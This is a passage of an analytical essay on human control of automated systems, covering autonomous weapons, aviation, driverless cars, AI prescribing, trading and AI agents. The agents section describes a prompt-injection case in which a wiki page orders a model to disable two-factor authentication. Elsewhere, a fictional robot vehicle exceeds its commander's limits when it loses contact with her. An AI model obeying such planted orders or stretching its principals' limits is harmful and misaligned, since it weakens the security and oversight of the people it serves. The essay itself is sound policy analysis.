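3. A person who attacks through a machine can meet the duties only if she knows roughly what it will do and can stop it when circumstances change.
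4. If the attack breaks the law, someone must answer for it, and it would be unfair to choose a person who lacked that knowledge and power.
5. So armed forces should not use weapons that leave everyone without them.

According to Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross supports the point about knowledge by contrasting a bullet's predictable path with an autonomous weapon, which can be unpredictable. Hindustan Times' *Rules about LAWS*, an opinion piece by the retired Indian colonel DPK Pillay, adds that human doubt is valuable. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a computer's warning of American nuclear missiles was a false alarm. One good decision is weak evidence that human judgment prevents mistakes, and a person was also in charge of every shot when the Vincennes mistakenly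 shot down an airliner.

The third premise is the easiest to attack. If a commander uses the weapon where circumstances hardly change, such as on the open sea, the power to stop it midway matters much less. A critic could also answer the second premise by arguing that a future machine might tell soldiers from civilians better than a frightened 19-year-old does. If that happens, the case will rest mostly on accountability.

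Legal rules can use loose terms, although critics often say that "meaningful" is too vague for one. Military lawyers, for example, judge commanders by what a "reasonable commander" would have done. Vagueness does more harm when a government can define the term to suit itself. Hepworth and colleagues mention that China backed a ban on lethal autonomous weapons in 2018, on criteria so implausible that hardly any weapon would have met them. This is a good reason to write a definition before signing anything, but a weak reason to drop the standard, particularly for a government that prefers the word "appropriate", which is also vague.

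Existing law forbids indiscriminate attacks whatever the weapon, and some delegates in Geneva argued that it therefore suffices. They are right that using a machine creates no exemption, but the law sets a test for the attack without specifying how an officer should prepare to meet it. The Cove observes that the American, British and NATO formulas all rest on the same body of law but differ in the procedures, training and records they imply. One army could give an officer twenty seconds to check a target and another twenty minutes, and both could say they were following the law. A control standard would at least require each army to justify the time it allows.

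Hepworth and colleagues raise a different objection, that control of this kind defeats the purpose of autonomy. An enemy can jam the live link that a weapon depends on, and waiting for a person slows the weapon down. They call it paradoxical to build an autonomous system and then hold it back until a human can keep up. This is a strong argument against requiring approval of every shot. It is weaker against tracking and tracing, which don't require anyone to watch continuously. The rules proposed by Human Rights Watch don't require approval of every shot either.

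### From control to command

Hepworth and colleagues propose "meaningful human command" as an alternative. They credit the term to a 2023 paper by S. K. Devitt, who borrowed an idea from medicine. Patients can write down in advance what care they want if they become too ill to say, and commanders could likewise write down what a weapon may do in various situations. Hepworth and colleagues base their own version on mission command, in which a superior sets the aim and limits and leaves the method to the subordinate, which in their version can be a machine.

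Commanders would have more to do before the mission and less during it. They would have to state the purpose, the priorities, the acceptable risk and the points at which the machine must report, all in a form it can process. They would also need to train with the machine to learn what it can and cannot do, and they would remain accountable for the result.

Designers would have to build machines with more autonomy, since a robot limited to a few fixed actions cannot interpret an aim or plan around an obstacle. They must translate the commander's intent into actions and constraints, shape the machine's preferences to fit legal and ethical limits, and make it report back clearly. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that part of this is still being researched. Questionnaires can measure how well a soldier understands a robot, but nobody has yet defined what it would mean for the robot to understand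 the soldier.

A fictional evacuation illustrates the idea. A soldier needs surgery, aircraft can't reach him, and the commander entrusts him to a robotic vehicle. It offers three routes, and she picks a partly covered one. She tells it to put concealment before speed, and to notify her with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey. When dust starts to reveal its position, the vehicle slows down, which adds 2 to 3%, and informs her. Then a fallen tree blocks the track. The detour would add 7%, so the vehicle messages her, but the message doesn't get through. The vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander approves it when she learns of it, and the soldier arrives alive.

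Hepworth and colleagues present the detour as good initiative, and for an ambulance it probably is. But the vehicle relaxed its commander's limits just when she could no longer enforce them. An armed drone that did the same might treat a target slightly outside its area as serving its commander's wider aim. Directive 3000.09, by contrast, requires a weapon that can't keep within its limits to stop or seek operator input. Meaningful human command could adopt a similar rule by separating the limits a machine may stretch from those it may never cross. The evacuation story doesn't make this distinction, which matters more for weapons than anything else in the proposal.

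The proposal's argument about accountability is also incomplete. Hepworth and colleagues argue that there is always a chain of responsibility because people decide to deploy the machine. That decision identifies a person, but the tracing condition also requires that the person understood what she was deploying. This would be harder to understand if a machine could divide its task and delegate the parts to other machines, as they envisage. They also suggest giving robots the equivalent of a rank, though under the American presidential memorandum of June 2026 only people can belong to the chain of command.

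### Three test cases

A close-in gun is a warship's last defence against missiles that get past its other defences. Once the crew switches it to automatic, it finds, tracks and shoots the missile, because there are only seconds left. On the open sea, the gun meets all three standards. The captain has almost no time to veto a particular shot, but she knows what the gun will shoot at and can turn it off. Even Human Rights Watch grants that the American exemption for this kind of local defence against objects "may be legitimate". The gun responds to speed and heading, which are a good proxy for the crew's reason to fire when the ship is far from land. The same gun is no longer under meaningful human control beside an airport, because speed and heading are not a good proxy there.

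The standards differ much more on a drone that keeps attacking after its link is cut. Suppose an operator has chosen a truck as the target when jamming cuts off her video and her ability to stop the attack. If the drone flies on and hits that truck, it behaves much like a fire-and-forget missile. If it misses and searches for another truck, it is an autonomous weapon without a supervisor. American policy would allow this after senior review. A treaty that required a working means of intervention would forbid it, and the standard of meaningful human command would allow it within the commander's limits.

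Two reports from Ukraine in 2026 come close to this case, although the drones in both apparently flew without a control link by design. In June, New Scientist reported a claim by Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, founder of the Ukrainian company Aero Center. According to Главком's summary, *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, ten small drones searched a stretch of front near Bakhmut about two years earlier, programmed to destroy whatever their software recognised. The operators saw no video and could not intervene. Piloted drones sent in afterwards found several soldiers dead and a truck destroyed. There is no footage of the attack, so the public evidence is Kokhanovskyi's own account at a press event, and he has a commercial interest in the test. Ukraine's defence ministry requires a person to confirm each target, though Kokhanovskyi says officials are discussing whether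 to relax the rule.

The other strike killed three civilians near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July. All accounts of it are based on one New York Times investigation. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, Ukrainian officials and specialists concluded that Russian operators had sent the drone to that station and that its software then selected the target, probably propane tanks. The drone failed to get around a neighbouring building and exploded there.

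The deaths and their location are well established, but the software's role is inferred. Investigators found commercial Nvidia computers in Russian drones that had no antennas for remote control. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that a missing antenna proves little alone, because a drone can follow a programmed route. Better evidence comes from a recovered module, whose unencrypted data included images of the terrain and code listing the kinds of object to attack. It is less clear whether this data describes the drone that killed the three people. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* reports that debris from that attack also contained such a computer, while The Insider mentions them only in other drones. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, called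 the attack the first documented case of its kind, if the findings hold up.

Even if they do hold up, the headline of Ruberry (2026), *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, is a little strong, because people chose the station. If the station was the target and the software only picked the spot to hit, the drone comes close to what the Pentagon would call semi-autonomous. If the operators only meant it to hit something in that area, it was autonomous. The strike also shows how little a control standard can do alone. A pilot with perfect video could have satisfied every definition of meaningful control while flying into the same propane tanks, at a place where civilians buy fuel.

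The Bakhmut account describes a clearer failure of human control. Kokhanovskyi said that the drones would destroy everything they found in the area. A lawful attacker would have had reason to stop if a soldier dropped his rifle and raised his hands, but nothing in the account suggests that the drones could respond to a surrender. American policy would require senior review of such a weapon because it targets people, and Human Rights Watch would ban it.

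A person who presses "approve" without information is securely in the loop but may have very little control. The Cove describes a fictional Australian officer who receives a strike recommendation at 2:47 a.m. It was produced by an allied model, using intelligence that an allied team she has never met spent 16 hours on, and the screen shows a confidence of 0.94. She has 90 seconds to decide, and her legal adviser needs 30 of them. Her training gave her no procedure for this, so she invents one.

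In 2024, +972 Magazine, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that the Israeli military had relied heavily in Gaza on target lists from a system called Lavender. Officers reportedly approved some recommendations after about 20 seconds. The military replied that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, that it helps analysts without replacing them, and that the magazine's figures were baseless. Outsiders cannot verify the approval time. If it is roughly right, those approvals count as "human involvement", but as "judgment" only on a generous reading. They do not count as meaningful human control, because the officer had neither the time nor the information to disagree. They also fail the tracing requirement, because the officer could not have explained why the person was a target.

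The Cove proposes modest, sensible remedies. An operator would read out the recommendation, its confidence score, the model and the source of the data, and the commander would acknowledge each aloud. A legal adviser would then ask whether the target is lawful on evidence that doesn't come from the AI. If the commander couldn't answer, she would know before authorising the strike that she was relying on the AI for that judgement.

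### Where governments stand

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus. Its expert group held its last session before the convention's review conference in September 2026. Pillay credits the session with progress on accountability, predictability and testing, but the group did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty. РБК-Україна's *Росія не зняла заперечень* reports that American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending the draft. They removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike, the safeguard an officer approving strikes most needs.

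The review conference opened on 16 November and ran past its scheduled end on the 20th into the early hours of the 21st. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted negotiations on binding rules to begin. The conference instead agreed on a mandate to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus within two years. The expert group will also recommend the instrument's legal status (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026), so the rules could be binding or optional (NPR, *Killer robots*, 2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) said it regretted the failure to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding law.

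Russia led the resistance to new law, which more than 100 states wanted. In October, 163 states had supported a call for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, summarising The Guardian, lists South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany among the opponents of a binding agreement. It also describes European and NATO states as open to a new protocol, so the positions of Britain, France and Germany are unclear. China and Iran also expressed support or openness, though China's earlier support for a ban suggests that its definitions should be checked first.

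States that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the consensus forum, as they did to ban cluster munitions in 2008. Pillay defends India's resistance to that route, arguing that it produces bans the main military powers ignore. He has a point, but the consensus forum is slow. Its members last adopted a new binding protocol in 2003, on explosive remnants of war.

The United States declined to commit to a binding treaty, but told the conference that presidents Trump and Xi had discussed the need for human control of autonomous weapons that same week. In China's account of the talks, which Catherine Thorbecke quotes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), AI should stay "always under human control". The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a narrower agreement, that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026), in *US, China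 leaders agree on human control of military SI*, found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. Both governments could keep to Bessent's version and still let an officer approve a target after 20 seconds, because that officer would be involved in the decision.

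## Who is in command of automated aircraft, cars, clinics and trading systems

Governments have given themselves two years to agree on rules for autonomous weapons. Civilian regulators could not wait that long because automated systems already direct pilots, drive paying passengers, renew prescriptions and trade shares. Their rules differ mainly in who may authorise a system, what limits apply, who can override it and who is accountable for the result.

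### Aircraft

Every airliner has a pilot in command, normally the captain. Under American regulations the pilot in command is directly responsible for the aircraft and has final authority over how to operate it, and the international rules are similar. Pilots must ordinarily obey air traffic controllers' instructions, but in an emergency the pilot in command may depart from any flight rule as far as the emergency requires. The regulator may require an explanation afterwards.

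Airliners also carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft and calculates from the replies whether any is on a collision course. The crew first hears a warning of traffic. If the other aircraft keeps closing, TCAS issues a "resolution advisory", an order to climb or descend, usually well under a minute before the two would meet. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate by radio so that their advisories are in opposite directions. The pilots normally fly the manoeuvre themselves, so TCAS cannot force them to follow the order.

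In 2002 the international rules left it unclear whether that order outranked a controller's. On the night of 1 July, a Tupolev airliner bound for Barcelona and a Boeing freighter bound for Brussels were at the same height, 36,000 feet, on crossing courses near the German town of Überlingen. A controller in Zürich, employed by the Swiss company Skyguide, was responsible for them both. He was working alone, and maintenance had taken his main telephone line and part of his conflict-warning system out of service. The BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident bureau, gives the sequence, shown here in seconds before the collision:

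- **50 seconds:** TCAS warns both crews of traffic.
- **43 seconds:** The controller notices the conflict and tells the Tupolev to descend quickly.
- **36 seconds:** TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew obeys. In the Tupolev, one pilot points out that "it says 'climb'", and another answers that the controller is guiding them down.
- **29 seconds:** The controller, who doesn't know about the TCAS orders, repeats his instruction. The Tupolev's crew acknowledges it and keeps descending.
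- **13 seconds:** The Boeing's crew reports a TCAS descent, too late for the controller to act on it.
- **8 seconds:** TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb faster.
- **0 seconds:** The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

An early press account, AIN's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* (2008), puts the TCAS order before the controller's. The official sequence is the reverse, which reflects better on the Tupolev's pilots. They had already begun to follow the controller's instruction when the automated system contradicted it, and they had about half a minute to decide which to obey.

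The aircraft collided because the Boeing crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev crew followed the controller. They would have stayed apart if both crews had followed TCAS, because the Tupolev would have climbed over the Boeing, or if both had listened only to the controller, because the Boeing would have stayed level while the Tupolev passed below. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* describes how ambiguous international rules had led national regulators and equipment makers to teach different responses. The report criticised Skyguide most, and the company accepted that it had not run its controller training and safety management properly.

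The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets flight rules, then required pilots to follow a TCAS resolution advisory even when a controller tells them the opposite, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. A controller who learns of an advisory must stop giving that aircraft instructions that would change its path until the crew reports that the conflict is over. Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, a page for professional pilots, notes that crews trained in the United States had always been taught to put TCAS first.

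This is a clear case of a machine's order outranking a human's, and it seems right. The controller often knows more about the surrounding traffic, but TCAS coordinates with the other aircraft, which matters more in the last half minute. The rule is also narrow. TCAS can order only a climb or a descent, and only when a collision is close, and the pilot in command can still refuse if the order would fly the aircraft into a mountain.

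### Driverless cars

A car has no equivalent of the controller, and once it drives itself it isn't obvious who the pilot in command is. Britain settled this in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, before most such cars had arrived. The transport secretary authorises a vehicle's self-driving features one by one. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, each authorisation must specify how people turn the feature on and off, where and when it may drive, and whether it needs someone in the car who could take over. The government's safety principles must aim for cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, which is a higher standard than the average driver, who is sometimes tired or drunk.

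Under the Act, every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or developer. This company is responsible for how the vehicle drives, according to *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a guide by the law firm CMS.

If the feature needs a person, that person is the "user-in-charge". The Act defines her as someone who is in the vehicle and in a position to control it, but is not controlling it. If she engages the feature on a motorway and the car runs a red light at the exit, she has committed no offence, because the car was driving. She still has a driver's other duties, such as having insurance. Taylor Wessing's *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act* lists the "transition demand", the car's request that she take over, among the exceptions to her immunity. If she sleeps through the demand and the time allowed runs out, she is responsible for the driving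 again.

The title "user-in-charge" is a little misleading, since the user isn't in charge for most of the journey. But her immunity is fair, because without it prosecutors could blame the person nearest the wheel for a decision she never made, a worry that the Uber test-car death in Arizona in 2018 made familiar. The weak point is the transition demand, the car's signal that she must take over. The car is most likely to issue one when the road has become difficult, and a user who has been reading needs time to work out what is going on. The fairness of the scheme therefore depends on how much time she gets.

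Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, some vehicles will carry only passengers or freight, with nobody in a position to drive. A licensed "no-user-in-charge operator" must oversee these journeys, and passengers have no more responsibility than they would on a bus. Much of this is still to come, and in June 2025 the government set the second half of 2027 as its target for bringing the Act fully into force.

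Robotaxis already carry passengers in the United States, mostly under state permits. Waymo, the largest American operator, uses software to drive its cars. When the software can't interpret something, such as a badly marked road closure, it can send a question to remote staff, who look through the car's cameras and answer or suggest a path. Waymo says that these workers do not steer the car and that the software can reject their suggestions. On that account, the remote worker is like a controller advising a pilot, but the software makes the final decision.

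A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 showed that this arrangement can create a hazard when cars wait for human approval. Waymo's cars can treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm first. With lights out across much of the city, the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and some cars blocked junctions. Waymo said afterwards that it would widen the cars' authority by giving them more information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

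It did so through a software update, whereas Britain's Act would set out the permitted circumstances in a public authorisation. American rules on accountability are catching up, at least in California, where police long had difficulty ticketing a car with no driver. Under a state law that took effect in July 2026, they can instead issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer.

### AI prescriptions in Utah

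Utah has gone further than most governments in writing down how a machine's authority should grow. In January 2026 the state announced a trial in which an AI system from Doctronic renews prescriptions. State and federal law technically don't allow this (Associated Press, *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?*, 2026), but Utah waived its own requirements and the federal Food and Drug Administration signalled that it didn't plan to intervene. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy issued the waiver under a 2024 law that lets it suspend rules temporarily for a test.

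The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets the terms for an automated system that renews prescriptions. A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle. The system checks a national prescription database, asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent illness, and decides whether to renew. It may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but may not start a new drug, alter a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. It must send doubtful cases to a doctor.

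The list of about 190 permitted drugs is broader than "routine renewal" suggests. It includes vitamins and hay-fever tablets, but also blood thinners and flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat. The state later dropped two drugs from the list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

Under the contract, doctors' involvement is meant to shrink in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy, which puts a human in the loop. For the next 1,000 patients, the system sends each renewal and a doctor checks it afterwards. After that, doctors review 5 to 10% of renewals each month. Press accounts differ from the contract. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that doctors review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug,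 and *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, in Fierce Healthcare, describes the second phase as a 10% sample. A 10% sample would be a much weaker check than the contract's requirement that a doctor check every renewal in that phase.

The contract's larger gap is that it sets no score the system must reach before doctors step back, although it lists things to measure, such as how often doctors agree with the system. Utah's later agreements set such thresholds. One covers psychiatric prescription renewals by a company called Legion, and another allows an app from Nolla Health to write first-time prescriptions for acne creams. The Utah Department of Commerce has published Legion's thresholds, and Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) gives Nolla's.

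| Pilot | Doctors review every case beforehand | Doctors review every case afterwards | Later checks | Agreement needed to advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% a month | None stated in the contract |
| Legion | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Monthly random sample | Over 98%, then over 99% |
| Nolla | First 100 patients | Next 400 patients | At least 10% a month | At least 95%, and no missed case that required a doctor |

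Doctronic's first results would fail Legion's test. Over five months, its system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. A second doctor then reviewed these cases and often approved the renewal, so at least one of the two doctors approved in 97% of cases. That figure is generous because the second doctor saw only the cases in which the first had hesitated, so the second review could raise the figure but not lower it.

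The system passed the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor, who considered this overcautious in 31% of them. Across both kinds of decision, doctors agreed with the system about 85% of the time. An unnecessary referral is a much smaller error than a dangerous renewal, so the 91% matters more. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how often two doctors would agree about the same patients. The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. Fierce Healthcare reports that the state has begun an independent review.

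About three months in, the state had heard of no serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. In analyses it gave to the state, Doctronic rated the disagreements between its system and doctors as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. Outside testers found ways a determined user might exploit the system. A doctor was still approving every renewal, so the lack of reported serious incidents mostly shows that the AI and the doctor are safe together and is weak evidence about the AI alone.

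Seven months after the launch, the trial was still in its first phase, so no renewal had been issued on the machine's authority alone. The twelve-month agreement was due to expire in late October 2026 unless the state granted the one extension it allows.

Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That is a reasonable response to overcaution, but the doctors' reviews are evidence only about the version they reviewed. If the company retunes the system after 250 patients, it may then act alone in a version that no doctor has checked. Directive 3000.09 requires another senior review when an autonomous weapon is substantially changed. The Utah contract has no equally clear rule for new software, although the state can demand further safeguards and can end the agreement at any time, for any reason. TechTarget's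 *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that Michelle Mello, a Stanford health-law scholar, warned of this kind of "scope creep".

The dispute over who should have authorised the trial was sharper. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and 11 of its 14 members asked for an immediate suspension. The state refused. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that doctors had vetted the plan, a doctor was still approving every renewal and the board's role was advisory. They were right about the formal authority, but this was a poor way to treat the people who know most about disciplining bad prescribers. The state seems to have learned from it. Officials later formed a working group with the board, and Nolla met the board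 before its own trial began. A doctor chosen by the board will oversee the review of Nolla's prescriptions.

A prescription renewed by the AI still carries a clinician's name, but the state has promised not to discipline her for relying on the system, so long as she only lends her name and has no direct contact with the patient. An injured patient can still sue, and the company must cover any claims against the state offices involved. Doctronic has also bought malpractice insurance that holds the system to a doctor's standard, though Mello still considers the company's liability unclear. The waiver is fair to the clinician, who decided nothing. But a pharmacist who sees a doctor's name on a prescription normally assumes that the doctor takes professional responsibility for it, which is not the case here. The contract partly addresses this by requiring the company to tell pharmacists that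 a renewal came from an AI system.

### Trading systems

In trading, another computer often provides the most important oversight. Exchanges accept orders only through brokers, so every trading program operates on a broker's authority. The US market access rule, which took effect in 2011, requires that broker to set limits in advance. According to Mondaq, the main controls must deal with erroneous orders, duplicate orders and orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits. If a firm sets a $50 million limit and its program has used all of it, the control should refuse the next order before it reaches the exchange, even if the trader wants it to go through.

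Knight Capital, one of the largest American share-trading firms, had no such block on the morning of 1 August 2012. It had updated its order router, the software that sends trades to exchanges, for a new programme at the New York Stock Exchange, but a technician had failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers. On that server, the first eligible orders triggered old, defective code that could not recognise when an order had been filled, so it kept buying and selling. While trying to fix the fault with the market open, Knight's staff removed the new code from the other seven servers, which spread the problem to them.

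Knight traded more than 397 million shares in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million, which *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (Los Angeles Times, 2013) describes as pushing the firm to the edge of bankruptcy. Knight had a tool that monitored its risk, but *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (Quimbee) explains that nobody had linked it to order entry, so reaching the firm's capital limit did not stop the trading.

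The Knight failure lasted 45 minutes, which was long enough for people to intervene, and there had been a warning even earlier. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 automated emails that mentioned the router and identified an error. Advisor.ca notes that Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The firm also lacked written procedures for a failure of this kind. Its staff surely had the right to switch the router off, but they had no rule for when to do it, and every minute they spent on a repair was expensive.

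Knight settled for $12 million in the first case that the American markets regulator, the SEC (2013), brought under the rule. The regulator held the firm accountable for missing safeguards and inadequate reviews of its controls, and did not treat the technician's slip as the whole explanation. This was the right focus, because slips such as forgetting a server are inevitable. The rule also requires a broker's chief executive to certify the controls every year, which gives a senior person a reason to ask whether the limits are connected to the orders.

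### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act takes a different approach, with one standard of human oversight for many fields. Article 14 requires companies that supply "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate, an overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
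- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output in place of one's own checking
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

Another article requires organisations that use such a system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a police list, two qualified people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

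This describes real authority better than most of the rules above because it covers knowledge as well as the right to refuse. But much of it concerns design. Even if a supplier provides a stop button and a clear manual, the hospital can still give the overseer 400 cases a day. Asking a supplier to make the overseer "aware" of a bias is also odd, since awareness may not help her resist it.

Article 14 also applies to fewer of these systems than its wording suggests. The Act's high-risk list covers areas such as hiring, education, credit scoring, policing and border control, together with AI in certain regulated products. An AI that renewed prescriptions would probably be covered as a medical device, but share-trading programs are not on the list. The Act leaves the details for cars and aircraft to separate transport laws and excludes military systems.

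The Act as adopted in 2024 set start dates of 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and 2 August 2027 for regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, partly because the technical standards that companies need were not ready. Unless the postponement took effect in time, the duties for the listed uses have applied since August 2026.

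### What the fields share and where they differ

All four fields set checkable limits on the machine: a vertical manoeuvre, a stretch of road, a list of drugs, a sum of money. These limits are easier to verify than "appropriate levels of human judgment". Civilian regulators can set them partly because their tasks are narrower. Renewing a prescription for hay-fever tablets, for example, doesn't require a judgment about proportionality.

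The four fields differ over whether the human or the machine should prevail when they disagree. A doctor in Utah's first phase can overrule the AI, and a pharmacist can send the AI's prescription renewal back to a doctor. In trading, the computer that enforces a trading limit should overrule the trader. A Waymo car can reject a remote worker's advice. Only aviation has a public rule for which of two conflicting legitimate orders to follow, and that rule became clear only after 71 people had died. Anyone who adds a second source of orders to a system, whether human or automated, should write such a rule first.

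Whoever has control is usually accountable, but the arrangements differ. The pilot in command keeps both control and accountability. Britain's Act moves responsibility for the driving from the person in the seat to a company, while the market access rule leaves responsibility with the broker. Utah has excused the named prescriber from discipline, so injured patients are left to pursue a company whose liability is untested.

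The fields also differ in how much time there is to correct a mistake. If a doctor finds a bad prescription renewal the next morning, she can often call the patient before much harm is done, so review after the fact is a sensible second stage for many drugs, though less so for flecainide. A broker can sometimes unwind a bad trade at a cost, but a pilot who follows the wrong order has no later chance to correct the mistake. Utah's phases are therefore a good model for slow, reversible decisions, but a poor one for a car at a junction or a gun at an air base.

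## How companies give AI agents authority to act

In a single afternoon, an AI agent can make slow, reversible decisions, such as drafting a letter that someone will read the next day, and fast, irreversible ones, such as deleting a file that nobody can restore. Companies define what an agent may do partly through the model, which developers train to give some people's instructions more weight than others', and partly through the credentials, spending limits, approval steps and logs of the systems the agent uses.

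### Ranking instructions inside the model

A language model receives text from the company that built it, the business that deployed it, the customer using it and the web pages it opens. All of this text arrives in much the same form, so the model needs a way to tell which text to treat as instructions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company's models should behave, ranks instructions by their source, a ranking OpenAI calls the chain of command.

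| Level | Where the instruction comes from | What can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, in the Spec and its detailed policies | Nothing |
| System | OpenAI, in the Spec or in a message to the model | Root rules, or a system message from OpenAI |
| Developer | The business that builds an application on the model | Root and system rules |
| User | The person using the application | Any level above |
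| Guideline | Defaults that OpenAI has written into the Spec | Any level above, even by implication |
| No authority | Web pages, files, quoted text and the output of tools | Does not count as an instruction unless someone with authority makes it one |

If a shop tells its sales agent not to promote competitors, a customer can't override that instruction, because the shop is the developer and outranks her. The lowest level of authority matters most for agents, because they spend much of their time reading text by strangers. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a harder case from OpenAI's Model Spec, in which an employee tells the model to apply the security rules on her company's internal wiki. Her request gives the page some authority, but the page also contains an order to switch off two-factor authentication and make outside accounts administrators. The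 model should stop and ask her, since someone may have tampered with the page.

For longer jobs, the 2025 text requires the model and the user to agree on a scope that sets which sub-goals the model may pursue, what it may spend or disturb, and when it must pause for approval. OpenAI suggests recording this in a form with fields for the permitted tools, the deadline and the maximum cost. Every scope must also have a shutdown timer, after which the model does nothing until someone confirms a new scope. With this time limit, the scope has nearly all the terms of a complete delegation.

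OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it explains that models taking more consequential actions need judgment for situations their instructions don't address. It reorganised the text around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Authority is divided much as before. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI sets the limits, developers direct their applications within them, and users steer the work within the bounds set by both.

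In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions and also found the ranking fundamentally unchanged. Some smaller changes affect delegation. The model must not get round a prohibition by handing the forbidden step to another agent. Under a new section, it should support correction and shutdown, and report signs that someone has compromised its oversight. OpenAI also moved the principle of controlling side effects from root level to user level, so a user can now explicitly override it. This probably makes little difference in ordinary use, because users could already agree to side effects when they set the scope. But a careless user may now waive a protection that also benefits other people.

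Anthropic has a comparable document, a constitution for its Claude models. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. Rules are useful for delegation because anyone can check whether an agent exceeded its budget, while it is much harder to check whether it acted with good character. Character might help more in the many situations agents face that no rule covers.

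Whichever document a company uses, training gives the model only a tendency to behave as the document describes. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested how strong that tendency was in six leading models by giving them conflicting constraints of different priority and checking which ones they obeyed. The models were inconsistent even in conflicts over formatting, which involve no moral dilemma. Separating system messages from user messages didn't make the models rank instructions reliably. They also favoured certain types of constraint whatever their assigned priority, so they could follow an instruction because of its content, regardless of who had the authority to give it. Careful prompting and further training helped only modestly.

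Those models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones may well rank simple instructions much better, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often today's agents get the order wrong. It is better evidence that writing down a hierarchy and labelling the messages doesn't by itself make a model follow it. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully reflect the revised Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

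### Limits outside the model

An agent told by its manager to spend no more than $500 will tend to comply if its training has worked. If she instead gives it a payment card with a $500 limit, it can't spend more on that card, whatever it concludes about her wishes. The card is a constraint because it works even when the model's judgment fails. A limit written only in an agent's instructions has a weakness similar to that of Knight Capital's risk monitor, which could not stop an order.

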